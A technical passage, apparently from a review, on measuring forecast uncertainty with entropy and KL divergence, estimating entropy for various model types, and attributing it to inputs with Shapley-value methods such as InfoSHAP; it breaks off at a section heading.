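Entropy can even fall on the logarithmic scale while rising on the original scale. Suppose the mean of ln *Y* moves from 0 to 3 and its standard deviation halves from 1 to 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, entropy falls by 0.693 nats, and the forecast becomes more certain in percentage terms. On the original scale, entropy rises by 2.307 nats, and the forecast becomes less certain in absolute terms, with the 95% interval widening from 0.14–7.1 to 7.5–53.5.

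Raman and colleagues' reassurance about changes of unit therefore covers linear rescaling but not logarithms. Saliency curves for sales and log sales may peak at different moments. The analyst should choose the scale on which errors matter to the person using the forecast, and report that scale. Outcomes from a finite list do not have this problem, because relabelling them does not change their probabilities.

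### Earlier uses in physics and weather forecasting

Comparing forecasts made with and without some piece of information is much older than explainable AI. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to detect whether one process influences another. It measures how much the past of a series *Y* helps to predict the next value of a series *X*, beyond what the past of *X* already reveals. In the simplest case, with one past step of each series, it is

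$$T_{Y\to X} = H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t) - H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t, Y_t).$$

Schreiber defined transfer entropy as the average KL divergence between the forecasts with and without *Y*. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, gives the formula above, which is an average fall in entropy. The definitions agree because the KL divergence and the fall in entropy both average to the mutual information conditional on the past of *X*.

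Conditioning on the past of *X* removes information that the two series merely share. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighbouring sites alternated in a fixed pattern. Their ordinary mutual information was 1 bit (0.693 nats), but their transfer entropy was zero because neither site passed new information to the other. Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to data from a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, and found more information passing from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate. He cautioned that both might be responding to a common trigger.

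Transfer entropy describes a whole process, not one forecast. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) derived a local version for single moments, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the value that actually occurred:

$$\ln \frac{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t, y_t)}{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)} .$$

This is the reduction in log loss due to *Y*, so it can be negative and can be computed only once the outcome is known. Its average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under the fuller forecast, is the KL divergence for that moment, which can be computed before the outcome is known.

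Weather and climate researchers compare a forecast with climatology, the long-run distribution of the weather for the place and season. In *A Conceptual Framework for Predictability Studies* (1999), Schneider and Griffies proposed predictive power, a measure based on information theory that linear changes of coordinates do not affect. In 2002 Richard Kleeman proposed the KL divergence of the forecast from climatology, which his field calls relative entropy. This measure fits the definition of predictability that DelSole adopts in *Predictability and Information Part I* (2003), under which an event is predictable if observations change its distribution in any way.

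Tippett and colleagues, in *Potential Utility of Climate Predictions*, use Kleeman's formula for Gaussian forecasts, given at the start of this section, and point out that sea surface temperatures can raise relative entropy (the KL divergence) by narrowing the distribution or by shifting its mean. Suppose that seasonal rainfall, on a standardised scale, normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that warm water in the Pacific changes the forecast to mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.9. Entropy falls by only 0.105 nats, while the KL divergence is 1.135 nats, of which the shift in the mean contributes 1.125. This forecast would be very useful to a farmer, but the change in entropy barely reflects that.

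Kleeman's 2011 review, *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability*, suggests that such cases are common. Researchers traditionally assumed that some forecasts are better than others because their starting conditions are more stable, which affects the forecast's spread. Preliminary calculations indicated that in certain weather and climate applications, it may matter more how far the starting conditions are from the average state, which affects the forecast's mean.

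### Choosing between them

The change in entropy measures how much more or less certain the forecast became after an observation. This matters when someone is deciding whether to act now or wait for more data, or how large a safety margin to keep. The KL divergence measures how much the observation changed the forecast as a whole. A doctor whose patient's risk has jumped from 10% to 90% needs the KL divergence, because the change in entropy is zero. Where both matter, an analyst can report the signed change in entropy next to the KL divergence. A large divergence with little change in entropy then means that the forecast has changed substantially but is about as uncertain as before.

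## Computing the entropy of a forecast

How hard it is to compute a forecast's entropy depends on what the model outputs. Some models give a formula for the whole distribution, some give the distribution one step at a time, and others give only samples of possible futures. The method used to compute the entropy can change which observation appears to matter most.

### Gaussian forecasts

The easiest case is a model that outputs one Gaussian distribution for all *d* values in the future window at once. It consists of a mean for each value and a covariance matrix *K*, which holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances between values elsewhere. Its entropy is

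$$h = \tfrac12 \ln\left[(2\pi e)^d \det K\right].$$

The determinant shrinks when individual variances shrink or when the values become more strongly correlated. Two future steps that each have a standard deviation of 1 have a joint entropy of 2.84 nats if they are independent and 2.01 nats if their correlation is 0.9, because knowing the value at one step then leaves less uncertainty about the other.

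Many models set all the covariances to zero. The determinant is then the product of the variances, and the entropy is a sum over the individual values:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac12 \ln\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2\right).$$

With many values, a computer may round a small determinant to zero. Software avoids this by computing the log-determinant from the Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix *L* for which *LLᵀ* = *K*. The log-determinant is twice the sum of the logarithms of *L*'s diagonal entries. The bike-rental model that Koenen and colleagues tested outputs this factor directly. They note that some other families, such as the multivariate Student-t distribution, also have closed formulas for entropy.

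A closed formula takes very little time to evaluate. When Raman and colleagues analysed a person leaving a group at a cocktail party, running the model took 50 milliseconds and computing the saliency took 2 milliseconds.

Entropy adds up over the predicted values, so it also grows with the length of the future window. If every standard deviation in a 45-step window of independent values falls by 10%, the entropy falls by 4.74 nats, compared with 0.105 nats for a single step. Saliency scores for windows of different lengths are therefore comparable only if the analyst first divides the entropy by the number of predicted values.

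### Mixtures of Gaussians

A single Gaussian cannot represent a pedestrian who may pass on either side, so some models output a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. One such model is Trajectron++, the vehicle forecaster in Raman and colleagues' driving test.

No closed formula is known for the entropy of a mixture. Joudeh and Škorić (2025), in *Numerical evaluation of Gaussian mixture entropy*, review the available approximations and add their own. A simple upper bound adds the uncertainty about which component applies to the average entropy of the components:

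$$h \le \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{1}{p_j} + \sum_j p_j h_j ,$$

where *p_j* is the weight of component *j* and *h_j* its entropy. The bound is almost exact when the components barely overlap, which is why the pedestrian example could simply add ln 2 to the entropy of one peak. On Joudeh and Škorić's test mixtures, whose components overlapped more, it was 3% to 19% too high.

Overlap matters most when it changes from one observed window to the next. Suppose the two peaks gradually move together until they coincide. The true entropy falls by 0.693 nats. The bound stays the same because the weights and component entropies don't change, so entropy saliency computed from the bound would be zero.

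Joudeh and Škorić instead replace the function −*f* ln *f* inside the entropy integral with a polynomial in the density *f*. They can integrate each power of a Gaussian mixture exactly, which gives an explicit formula. The approximation had an error below 1% on their low-dimensional examples. On an eight-dimensional mixture, it remained fairly accurate up to degree 7 and then diverged, probably because of rounding errors. Percentage errors can mislead here because differential entropy has no natural zero. An explanation depends on the error in nats, and a 1% error is 0.005 nats if the entropy is 0.5 nats but 0.2 nats if it is 20 nats.

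A slower method works for any density the model can evaluate. The analyst draws samples from the forecast and averages −ln *p*(*y*) over them. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, or several well-separated peaks of equal height and width, the standard error of this average is 0.71 divided by the square root of the number of samples, or 0.007 nats with 10,000 samples.

### Models that generate one step at a time

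An autoregressive model forecasts one step, draws a value from that forecast, feeds the value back in as if it had happened, and forecasts the next step. A single run therefore gives the step-two distribution only for the value drawn at step one. Computing the joint distribution of the two steps requires the step-two forecast for every possible step-one value.

The chain rule of entropy shows what is missing. For two steps,

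$$h(Y_1,Y_2) = h(Y_1) + \mathbb{E}\left[h(Y_2 \mid Y_1 = y_1)\right],$$

where the expectation is over all values *y*₁ that the model might draw. Raman and colleagues replace this average with the entropy for the one value drawn, and so add up the step entropies along a single path. They acknowledge that the result generally differs from the joint entropy.

The decoder, the part of the model that generates the future, carries an internal state from step to step. Raman and colleagues defend their method by arguing that in a well-trained model this state holds everything relevant to the next step, so the next forecast gives a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty. But the state depends on the value just drawn, so a good state makes the forecast right for that path, and other paths may still have very different entropies.

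Suppose step one is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Step two is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 after +1 and 0.1 after −1.

| Value drawn at step one | Entropy reported for step two (nats) |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1.42 |
| −1 | −0.88 |
| Correct average | 0.27 |

An entropy estimate from a single path is never correct. Suppose the observed window moves forward by one step and the forecast stays the same. If the model draws +1 before the shift and −1 after it, the estimate still falls by 2.30 nats. This gives a saliency of 5.30, compared with 0.48 for the pedestrian's sidestep, which was a real event.

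The approximation is exact when the step entropies do not depend on the values drawn, as in a random walk with a fixed step size, where the next step is equally uncertain from every position. The approximation is worst when an early event, such as a car entering a busy junction, determines how uncertain the rest of the forecast will be.

Averaging over many paths solves the problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* that the sum of step entropies along one randomly drawn path is an unbiased estimate of the joint entropy. An estimate from a single path is therefore noisy but correct on average. Koenen and colleagues average these estimates over many paths for DeepAR, an autoregressive forecasting model.

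The proof requires random draws. If +1 had a 51% chance and the software always fed back the most likely value, every run would give 1.42 nats for step two, and averaging more runs would not bring the estimate closer to the correct value of 0.29. Feeding back the mean also fails, because in the original example the mean of step one is 0, a value that never occurs.

The number of paths needed depends on how much the paths differ. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) recommends averaging exact step entropies instead of the negative log-probabilities of whole paths, because this removes the noise caused by the particular value drawn at each step. For language models, two to four paths were enough. In the example above, four paths would leave a standard error of 0.58 nats, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 530 paths. Using the same random numbers at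 neighbouring window positions also helps, because similar forecasts then tend to produce similar paths, and much of the noise cancels when one entropy estimate is subtracted from the other.

### Models that give only samples

Some models, including many diffusion models, generate sample futures but don't give the probability of each one, so the analyst has to estimate the entropy from the samples alone. Koenen and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

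**Nearest neighbours.** Where samples lie close together, the density must be high. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator measures the distance ε_i from each of *N* samples to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and computes

$$\hat h = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \ln c_d + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \varepsilon_i ,$$

where *c_d* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The estimator makes no assumption about the overall shape of the forecast, so it handles two peaks well. It does assume that the density is constant within each ball.

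That assumption fails when the predicted values depend strongly on one another, as successive positions of a pedestrian do. The samples then lie near a thin sheet or line, and most of each ball is empty. Lombardi and Pant (2015), in *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, explain that treating the whole ball as filled makes the estimated entropy too high. The error also grows with the number of dimensions. With 10,000 samples in up to 80 dimensions, it reached 35% on one family of distributions and about 150% on another, even though the dimensions were independent. Their version fits a small Gaussian around each sample instead of assuming a constant density, which kept the errors below 5% and 20% respectively.

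Adding samples reduces the bias only slowly. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, one per future step. Halving it therefore takes twice as many samples for one future step and 4,096 times as many for twelve. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, showed that in four or more dimensions, bias generally prevents the basic estimator from reaching the best possible accuracy. They correct this by combining the distances to several neighbours with suitable weights.

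The analyst can fit a Gaussian to the sampled paths by computing their covariance matrix and putting it into the formula for Gaussian entropy. This is fast, but there must be more paths than predicted values, or the determinant of the matrix is zero. With enough samples, the estimate is too high for any non-Gaussian forecast, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance.

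Having few samples causes an error in the other direction. If the forecast is Gaussian and has 12 steps, the fitted entropy is too low by about 0.87 nats on average with 50 paths and 0.04 nats with 1,000. This average error depends only on the numbers of steps and paths, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one entropy from another with the same numbers of both.

**A Gaussian copula.** A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from the shape of each variable's own distribution. Koenen and colleagues let each step have any shape and assume a Gaussian form only for the dependence:

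1. Draw *N* paths from the model for the same observed window.
2. For each future step, estimate the density of the sampled values by placing a small bump on each value and adding up the bumps.
3. Compute each step's entropy by averaging −ln of the estimated density over the samples, leaving out each sample's own bump when evaluating the density there.
4. Convert every value to its percentile within its step, and then to the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
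5. Compute the correlation matrix *R* of the converted values.
6. Add up the step entropies and correct for dependence:

$$\hat h = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat h_t + \tfrac12 \ln\det R .$$

The correction is zero when the converted values are uncorrelated and negative otherwise, so it misses any dependence that does not show up as correlation. In the autoregressive example, the value of step one determines the spread of step two but not its mean, so the correlation is zero. The copula would treat the two steps as independent and overestimate their joint entropy by about 0.43 nats.

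Koenen and colleagues tested the three methods on DeepAR forecasts of electricity use, with 12 two-hour steps and between 50 and 2,000 paths. They took reference values from the step distributions inside the model. When those were Gaussian, the Gaussian fit and the copula were both accurate, and the nearest-neighbour estimator improved more slowly as the number of paths grew. With Student-t distributions, which produce more extreme values, the error of the Gaussian fit increased with more paths, because at small sample sizes its downward error had offset the upward error from assuming the wrong shape. The copula greatly reduced this problem.

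Errors shared by all the entropies partly cancelled in the final attributions, but errors specific to certain inputs did not. The partial cancellation is encouraging for explanations, which depend on differences between entropies, although the test covered only one dataset and one type of model.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. To divide the entropy of one forecast among six groups of inputs, Koenen and colleagues evaluated 64 subsets of the groups, filled in the missing inputs 25 ways for each subset, and drew 1,000 paths for each filled-in version, or 1.6 million paths in total. Entropy saliency with 100 window positions and 1,000 paths per position would need 100,000.

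### How the estimator changes the explanation

The choice matters a lot for the pedestrian forecast, which has peaks at −1 and +1 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A single Gaussian fitted to both peaks has a variance of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 and puts most of its probability between them, where the forecast has almost none.

| Method | Entropy before (nats) | Entropy after (nats) | Fall (nats) | Saliency |
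|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian fit | 1.44 | −0.19 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| Density from bumps | 0.70 | −0.19 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The last row uses 1,000 samples and a common rule for the width of the bumps, 1.06 times the standard deviation divided by the fifth root of the sample size. The distance between the peaks increases the standard deviation, so the rule gives bumps 0.27 metres wide, which is wider than the peaks. The copula method has the same error unless the analyst chooses the width more carefully.

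With the Gaussian fit, the fall in entropy also depends on how far apart the options are. If the peaks were at −2 and +2 metres, the fitted entropy would fall by 2.31 nats, while the true entropy would still fall by 0.69 nats.

Fitting a Gaussian can change which moment ranks first. Suppose that elsewhere in the recording a single-peaked forecast narrows from a standard deviation of 0.54 metres to 0.2 metres, which removes 1 nat. The exact entropies rank this event first because it removed more uncertainty than the sidestep did. The Gaussian fit also gives 1 nat for this event, but it gives 1.63 nats for the sidestep and so ranks the sidestep first.

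### Futures with no uncertainty left

A forecast that allows only one future has a standard deviation of zero and a differential entropy of minus infinity. Each halving of the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 0.693 nats, so the entropy falls without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

Raman and colleagues met this problem in their simulated conversation. They fitted a Gaussian to the possible futures and, once the listener's nod left only one, set its standard deviation to 10⁻¹⁰. Some such floor is unavoidable with this approach, but its value then determines the size of the score. For one quantity whose standard deviation was 0.1 before the nod, the results would be:

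| Floor on the standard deviation | Fall in entropy (nats) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.6 | 21 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 133 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.7 | 429 |

The height of the peak is arbitrary, but the peak is at the nod in every row, so the simulation can still show that the method finds the right moment.

In a recording with several events, the floor can also determine how they rank by entropy reduction. Suppose a forecast gives a parked car's position a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and a new observation reduces it to zero. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the entropy falls by 16.1 nats. Elsewhere in the recording, the standard deviation of a moving car's position drops from 5 metres to 10 centimetres. This matters far more to another driver, but the entropy falls by only 3.9 nats. Raising the floor to 10⁻⁴ metres cuts the parked car's reduction to 2.3 nats, so the moving car ranks first.

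A better floor is based on the smallest difference that matters to the person using the forecast, or on the sensor's precision. If that value is δ, the analyst can add δ² to every variance before computing the entropy. With δ = 1 centimetre, the parked car's entropy falls by 0.005 nats and the moving car's still falls by 3.9 nats. Yes-or-no quantities, such as whether someone is speaking, need no floor because their discrete entropy cannot be negative.

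The determinant of a full covariance matrix can be zero even when every predicted value is uncertain. This happens if one value is an exact linear function of the others, as when a model forecasts the same distance in both metres and feet. Removing the redundant value solves the problem.

Sample-based estimates can hit the same limit. Chronos, a foundation model that Koenen and colleagues also tested, samples each value from a grid of 4,096 levels, so many of the samples for a single step may be identical. If a sample has at least *k* exact copies, the distance to its *k*-th neighbour is zero, and the nearest-neighbour formula returns minus infinity. Adding a little random noise to the samples prevents this, but the amount of noise acts as a floor and needs the same justification.

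## Dividing forecast entropy among the inputs with Shapley values

Entropy saliency shows when a forecast became certain, but it can't separate the effects of inputs observed at the same time. To separate them, we can use Shapley values to divide a measure of the forecast's uncertainty among the inputs.

Raman and colleagues doubted that Shapley methods suit probabilistic forecasts, because these methods need a model that outputs a single number and a probabilistic model outputs a distribution. Entropy solves this problem by reducing the distribution to one number, and Raman and colleagues use it this way in their own method. An analyst can also pass the entropy to ordinary Shapley software as if it were the model's prediction, as Watson and colleagues did in their method, InfoSHAP. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS 2023.

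### What a subset of inputs is worth

Watson and colleagues study five value functions. Each one defines a different Shapley calculation, or "game" in the language of game theory. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the forecast from all the inputs, and *p*(*y* | *x_S*) the forecast from only the inputs in the subset *S*. The second is the average of the full forecasts over the values that the missing inputs might take. The five value functions are

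$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{KL}(S) &= -D\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr),\\
v_{CE}(S) &= \int p(y\mid x)\,\ln p(y\mid x_S)\,dy,\\
v_{IG}(S) &= -H(Y\mid x_S),\\
v_{H}(S) &= H(Y\mid x_S),\\
v_{H^*}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y\mid x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],
\end{aligned}
$$

where *X*_rest stands for the missing inputs and the expectation runs over their possible values.

The first game values a subset of inputs by how close its forecast comes to the full forecast. The second uses cross-entropy, the average surprise under the subset's forecast at outcomes drawn from the full forecast. The two values differ only by the entropy of the full forecast, which is the same for every subset. Shapley values depend only on differences between subset values, so this constant cancels and both games give the same attributions.

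The third and fourth games use the entropy of the partial forecast, with opposite signs. A positive attribution means that an input made the forecast more certain in the information-gain game, but less certain in the subset-entropy game.

The fifth is the practical version, which Watson and colleagues use in all their experiments. It takes the entropy of each full forecast and then averages the entropies, whereas the subset-entropy game averages the forecasts over the missing inputs and then takes the entropy of the blend. Blending different forecasts adds uncertainty, so the subset-entropy result is never smaller than the practical one. The gap is the information that the missing inputs would provide on average.

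| Game | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|
| KL or cross-entropy | KL divergence of the full forecast from the forecast with no inputs |
| Information gain | Entropy with no inputs, minus entropy of the full forecast |
| Subset entropy | Entropy of the full forecast, minus entropy with no inputs |
| Practical | Entropy of the full forecast, minus its average over all records |

The practical game divides the difference between the forecast entropy and the global conditional entropy among the inputs. Koenen and colleagues also use this game, because the forecast from a subset of inputs is usually intractable, while the practical game needs only the trained model. For each subset, the software fills in the missing inputs from other records, runs the model on each completed record, and averages the entropies.

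### SHAP-KL

The KL game comes from *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023), which calls the method SHAP-KL. When an explanation of a classifier focuses on a single class, it gives low scores to evidence against that class, so a person who looks only at the top-ranked evidence will become too confident. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% when the word "denies" is left out of a note that the patient "denies chest pain". SHAP-KL instead favours inputs that keep the whole distribution close to the full forecast.

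Jethani and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, on records with randomly masked inputs so that it can forecast from subsets of the inputs. This avoids filling the gaps with values from other records, but the explanation depends on how well the surrogate approximates the original model.

They tested SHAP-KL by revealing inputs to a surrogate in order of importance and averaging the log-likelihood of the correct label, where higher is better. SHAP-KL had a noticeable advantage on only one of the three datasets, heart recordings, where it scored −0.073 and ordinary SHAP scored −0.097. The two scored almost the same on eye images (−1.596 and −1.598) and discharge notes (−0.618 and −0.615). Like the other uses of the KL divergence, SHAP-KL explains how far the inputs moved the forecast, not whether they made it more certain.

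### A worked example

Suppose again that *Y* is normally distributed with mean *X* and standard deviation *Z*. This time *Z* is 1 or 4 with equal probability, and *X* is independent of *Z*. The full forecast has an entropy of 1.419 nats when *Z* is 1 and 2.805 nats when *Z* is 4, so the average is 2.112 nats.

For a record with *Z* = 4, the value of the practical game is 2.112 nats when no inputs are known. Adding *Z* raises it to 2.805 nats, whether or not *X* is known, and adding *X* never changes it. *Z*'s Shapley value is therefore +0.693 nats, and *X*'s is zero. For a record with *Z* = 1, *Z*'s Shapley value would be −0.693 nats.

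The other games also need a distribution for *X*. Let it be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and take the record *X* = 3, *Z* = 4. All values are in nats.

| | KL game | Subset entropy | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no inputs | −0.27 | 2.84 | 2.11 |
| Value with *X* only | −0.20 | 2.37 | 2.11 |
| Value with *Z* only | −0.22 | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| Value with both | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
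| **Attribution to *X*** | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
| **Attribution to *Z*** | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In the subset-entropy game, *X* receives −0.35 because someone who learns *X* can predict *Y* more precisely. In the practical game, it receives zero because the forecast is equally wide for every value of *X*. The subset-entropy game credits inputs for the information they provide, which is what an analyst needs to know when deciding which sensors to buy. Someone who wants to know why today's forecast is so uncertain needs the practical game, which credits inputs only if their values make this forecast wider or narrower than usual.

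What counts as usual depends on the reference records. If *Z* were 4 in 90% of them, the average entropy would be 2.667 nats, and *Z*'s Shapley value for the same record would be only +0.139. The forecast would be just as uncertain as before, but that uncertainty would no longer be unusual. Analysts should therefore report which reference population they used.

### What a zero attribution means

Standard Shapley explanations can give an input zero even if the outcome depends on it, as they did with *Z* in the earlier example. By contrast, Watson and colleagues prove that in the first four games, an input contributes nothing to a subset *S* in every possible record if and only if the outcome is independent of that input once the inputs in *S* are known.

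The link is weaker for a single record, because an input can be relevant in general but contribute nothing in one case. If an alarm sounds whenever either of two sensors trips, the second sensor adds no information once the first has tripped, and the theorem guarantees that its contribution is then zero.

The reverse doesn't always hold, because effects can cancel. Watson and colleagues give an example with two fair coin tosses, *X* and *Z*, each recorded as 0 or 1, and an event whose probability is 0.3 + 0.4*X* − 0.2*Z*. Before either toss is known, the event has a 40% chance. Learning that *X* is 1 raises the chance to 60%. If *Z* is also 1, the full forecast is 50%. This is equally far from 40% and 60%, so *X* contributes zero in the KL game when it is added first. It also contributes zero in the entropy games, because chances of 40% and 60% have the same entropy.

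The theorem shows that the distributions that allow exact cancellation have measure zero, so a randomly chosen distribution would almost never allow it. But Watson and colleagues warn that near-cancellation may be quite common in finite data. The theorem also describes contributions to one subset at a time, whereas a Shapley value averages over many subsets, so positive and negative contributions can offset each other again in the average.

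The most important limit is that the theorem does not cover the game used in practice. In the worked example, that game assigns *X* a value of zero in every record, although *X* sets the mean of the outcome. A zero from InfoSHAP in this game means the input does not affect the forecast's width, so it is not a reason to drop the input from the model.

### A range for the attributions

An analyst may also want to know whether an input's attributions stay close to zero across a population. Watson and colleagues use conformal inference, a technique that gives guarantees from the ranks of past values without assuming any particular distribution:

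1. Split the data in half, and train the model on the first half.
2. Compute the input's Shapley value for every record in the second half.
3. Sort these values and cut off an equal share at each end, such as 5% for a 90% range.

A new record's Shapley value should then fall inside the range at least 90% of the time. With 1,000 sorted values, the published rule sets the range from the 51st smallest to the 951st. A new value is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 gaps between and around the sorted values, and 900 of those gaps lie inside the range. The coverage is 89.9%, slightly below the stated guarantee. Rounding the lower rank down to 50 instead of up to 51 raises the coverage to just above 90%.

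The guarantee covers the spread of attributions across records. It does not give a margin of error for a particular forecast's attribution or show whether the model's uncertainty is right. Watson and colleagues add that a narrow range around zero is necessary but not sufficient evidence that an input is uninformative.

### Experiments

The clearest test of InfoSHAP uses simulated data in which separate inputs control the mean and the variance. Watson and colleagues adapted the Friedman benchmark, a standard regression test with ten inputs between 0 and 1. The outcome was

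$$10\sin(\pi X_6X_7)+20(X_8-0.5)^2+10X_9+5X_{10}+\varepsilon ,$$

and the standard deviation of the noise ε came from the same kind of formula applied to *X*₁ to *X*₅, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained one model on 2,000 records to predict the mean, and a second to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. The entropy of a Gaussian is half its log variance plus a constant, so dividing the second model's output is equivalent to dividing entropy, apart from a factor of two.

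On 1,000 test records, the attributions for each model clustered around zero for the five inputs that should not matter to it. In the variance model, the 90% conformal range, averaged over 50 repetitions, was −0.477 to 1.025 for *X*₄, which affects the variance, and −0.047 to 0.103 for *X*₇, which doesn't. The narrowest range among the five relevant inputs was almost three times as wide as the widest among the irrelevant ones. The ranges contained between 89.5% and 90.4% of new attributions, against a target of 90%.

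This is good evidence that the method separates the two roles when the variance model is accurate. But the simulation was easier than most forecasting problems because it had independent inputs and thousands of independent records.

In a harder version of the experiment, Watson and colleagues deleted cells from the data at random. They ranked the inputs by the size of their attributions and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a relevant input ranked above an irrelevant one. With 5,000 training records and half the cells missing, the AUC was 0.682, where 0.5 is guessing. They call the ranking reliable, but nearly a third of such pairs are in the wrong order, which would make it a weak basis for deciding which missing values to pay for.

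Another experiment tested whether the method could find the source of a shift in the data. It used four classification datasets from the public UCI repository, covering breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar. Watson and colleagues trained a model on 80% of each dataset, then added a little random noise to one input in the remaining 20%. The altered input received unusually large attributions in all four datasets, even though its values rarely left the range seen in training. Some of these attributions were negative, so an unfamiliar value can also make a model more certain. The result is promising, but the experiment altered only one input per dataset and compared the attributions before and after by eye.

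InfoSHAP can also explain the epistemic or aleatoric part of the entropy separately if the model provides an ensemble. In images of handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 lowered epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle of an 8 raised it. These explanations look sensible, but nobody knows the correct attribution for a pixel. With two classes, entropy is a fixed function of the predicted probability, so an explanation of the entropy closely resembles an explanation of the prediction. Explaining the entropy adds more information when the forecast's spread can change independently of its mean.

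### Past time steps as players

None of these experiments involved forecasting. To apply the practical game to a forecast, an analyst has to decide which parts of the observed window count as separate inputs, or "players". The finest choice is to treat each cell of the window as a player, as TempShap does. Replacing TempShap's squared error with average forecast entropy would make it attribute uncertainty instead of error.

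The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs. Watson and colleagues point out that small and large subsets carry most of the weight in the Shapley formula. With 40 inputs, just over 0.1% of the subsets account for half the weight, but that is still almost 600 million subsets.

Sampling random orders takes less computation. For the weather dataset with 336 cells, each order takes 337 evaluations. Zhao and colleagues use 32 pairs of orders by default to measure when a variable matters, or 21,568 evaluations per window. TempShap needs only one model run per evaluation because it fills missing cells with a fixed average. With 25 fill-ins per subset, the entropy version would need about 539,000 forecasts. If the model gave only samples, drawing 1,000 paths per forecast would bring the total to about 539 million paths.

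Raman and colleagues ran DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based tool for neural networks, on the cocktail party recording. It took 13.5 minutes, partly because it had to explain each predicted value separately. If the window's joint entropy were the only output, DeepSHAP would have just one number to explain.

Grouping inputs into larger players reduces the computation. If an analyst divides 24 hours into six four-hour blocks, there are only 64 subsets, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. Kim and Park's *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also groups related variables, so one player can cover several variables over a stretch of time.

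Larger players lower the resolution of the attribution. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data in which one variable mattered around step 9 and another around step 17. TempShap placed the centres at 9.4 and 16.4, while GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5, which reverses their order. The test did not use entropy, but the loss of resolution comes from the size of the players, so it would apply to entropy as well.

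### Neighbouring steps that carry the same information

Successive readings often contain the same information. Suppose ten consecutive readings all show that a pedestrian has chosen a side, and any one of them alone removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The Shapley value divides the credit equally, so each reading receives −0.069. If the camera recorded twice as often, each of the 20 readings would receive −0.035.

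The pedestrian's behavior is the same, but the attribution to each step of the event is now half as large. A brief glance that appeared in a single reading and removed only 0.1 nats would rank above every one of these steps. Attributions to single steps therefore depend on the sampling rate. Summing them over the whole event or treating the event as one block avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to know when the event begins and ends.

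A related weakness is that the conformal guarantee assumes records are independent draws from one population. Neighbouring windows from a single series share most of their values, and the series may drift, so the 90% coverage in the simulation is no evidence that coverage would reach 90% on such windows.

### Filled-in histories that change the entropy

Raman and colleagues' objection to stitched-together histories also applies to entropy. It may be more serious there, because many models base their uncertainty on how rough the recent past is.

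For example, a simple model might observe three values and issue a Gaussian forecast whose variance is the average of the two squared changes between successive values. In the record to be explained, the first change is 3 and the second is 1, so the variance is 5. In a typical record, both changes are 1, so the variance is 1. The forecast entropy is therefore 0.805 nats higher than in the typical record, entirely because the first change is larger.

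Suppose the software fills in missing values from a typical record whose level differs by about 14. Every subset that mixes the two records then contains at least one jump of that size, which adds about 196 to the sum of squares, far more than the real changes add.

| Value | Shapley attribution (nats) |
|---|---|
| First | 0.272 |
| Second | 0.272 |
| Third | 0.262 |

The attributions add up to the correct total, 0.805, because the full record and the typical record are both realistic. But the third value receives almost as much as the other two, although it had no part in the large change. Because of the jumps, the attributions no longer show where the uncertainty came from, and the analyst could not detect this from the total.

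Filling the gaps with a constant average causes the opposite error. Replacing all three values with the same number makes the changes between them zero and the forecast infinitely certain.

A better approach draws the missing values from their distribution given the known ones, so that the completed history stays smooth. The *shapr* software (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) does this and also handles time series models with several forecast horizons. Watson and colleagues compared five ways of filling in missing values in a simulation with four correlated inputs, where they could calculate the true entropy attributions. No method was best throughout, but those that accounted for the correlations tended to do better as the correlations grew stronger.

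Conditional filling can give credit to a variable that the model ignores if that variable moves together with one the model uses, because knowing the first changes the plausible values of the second. The attribution then describes the relationships in the data as well as the model's behaviour. This may help a domain expert looking for early signs of an event, but it is a fault when an engineer wants to check what the model responds to.

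### Keeping the steps in order

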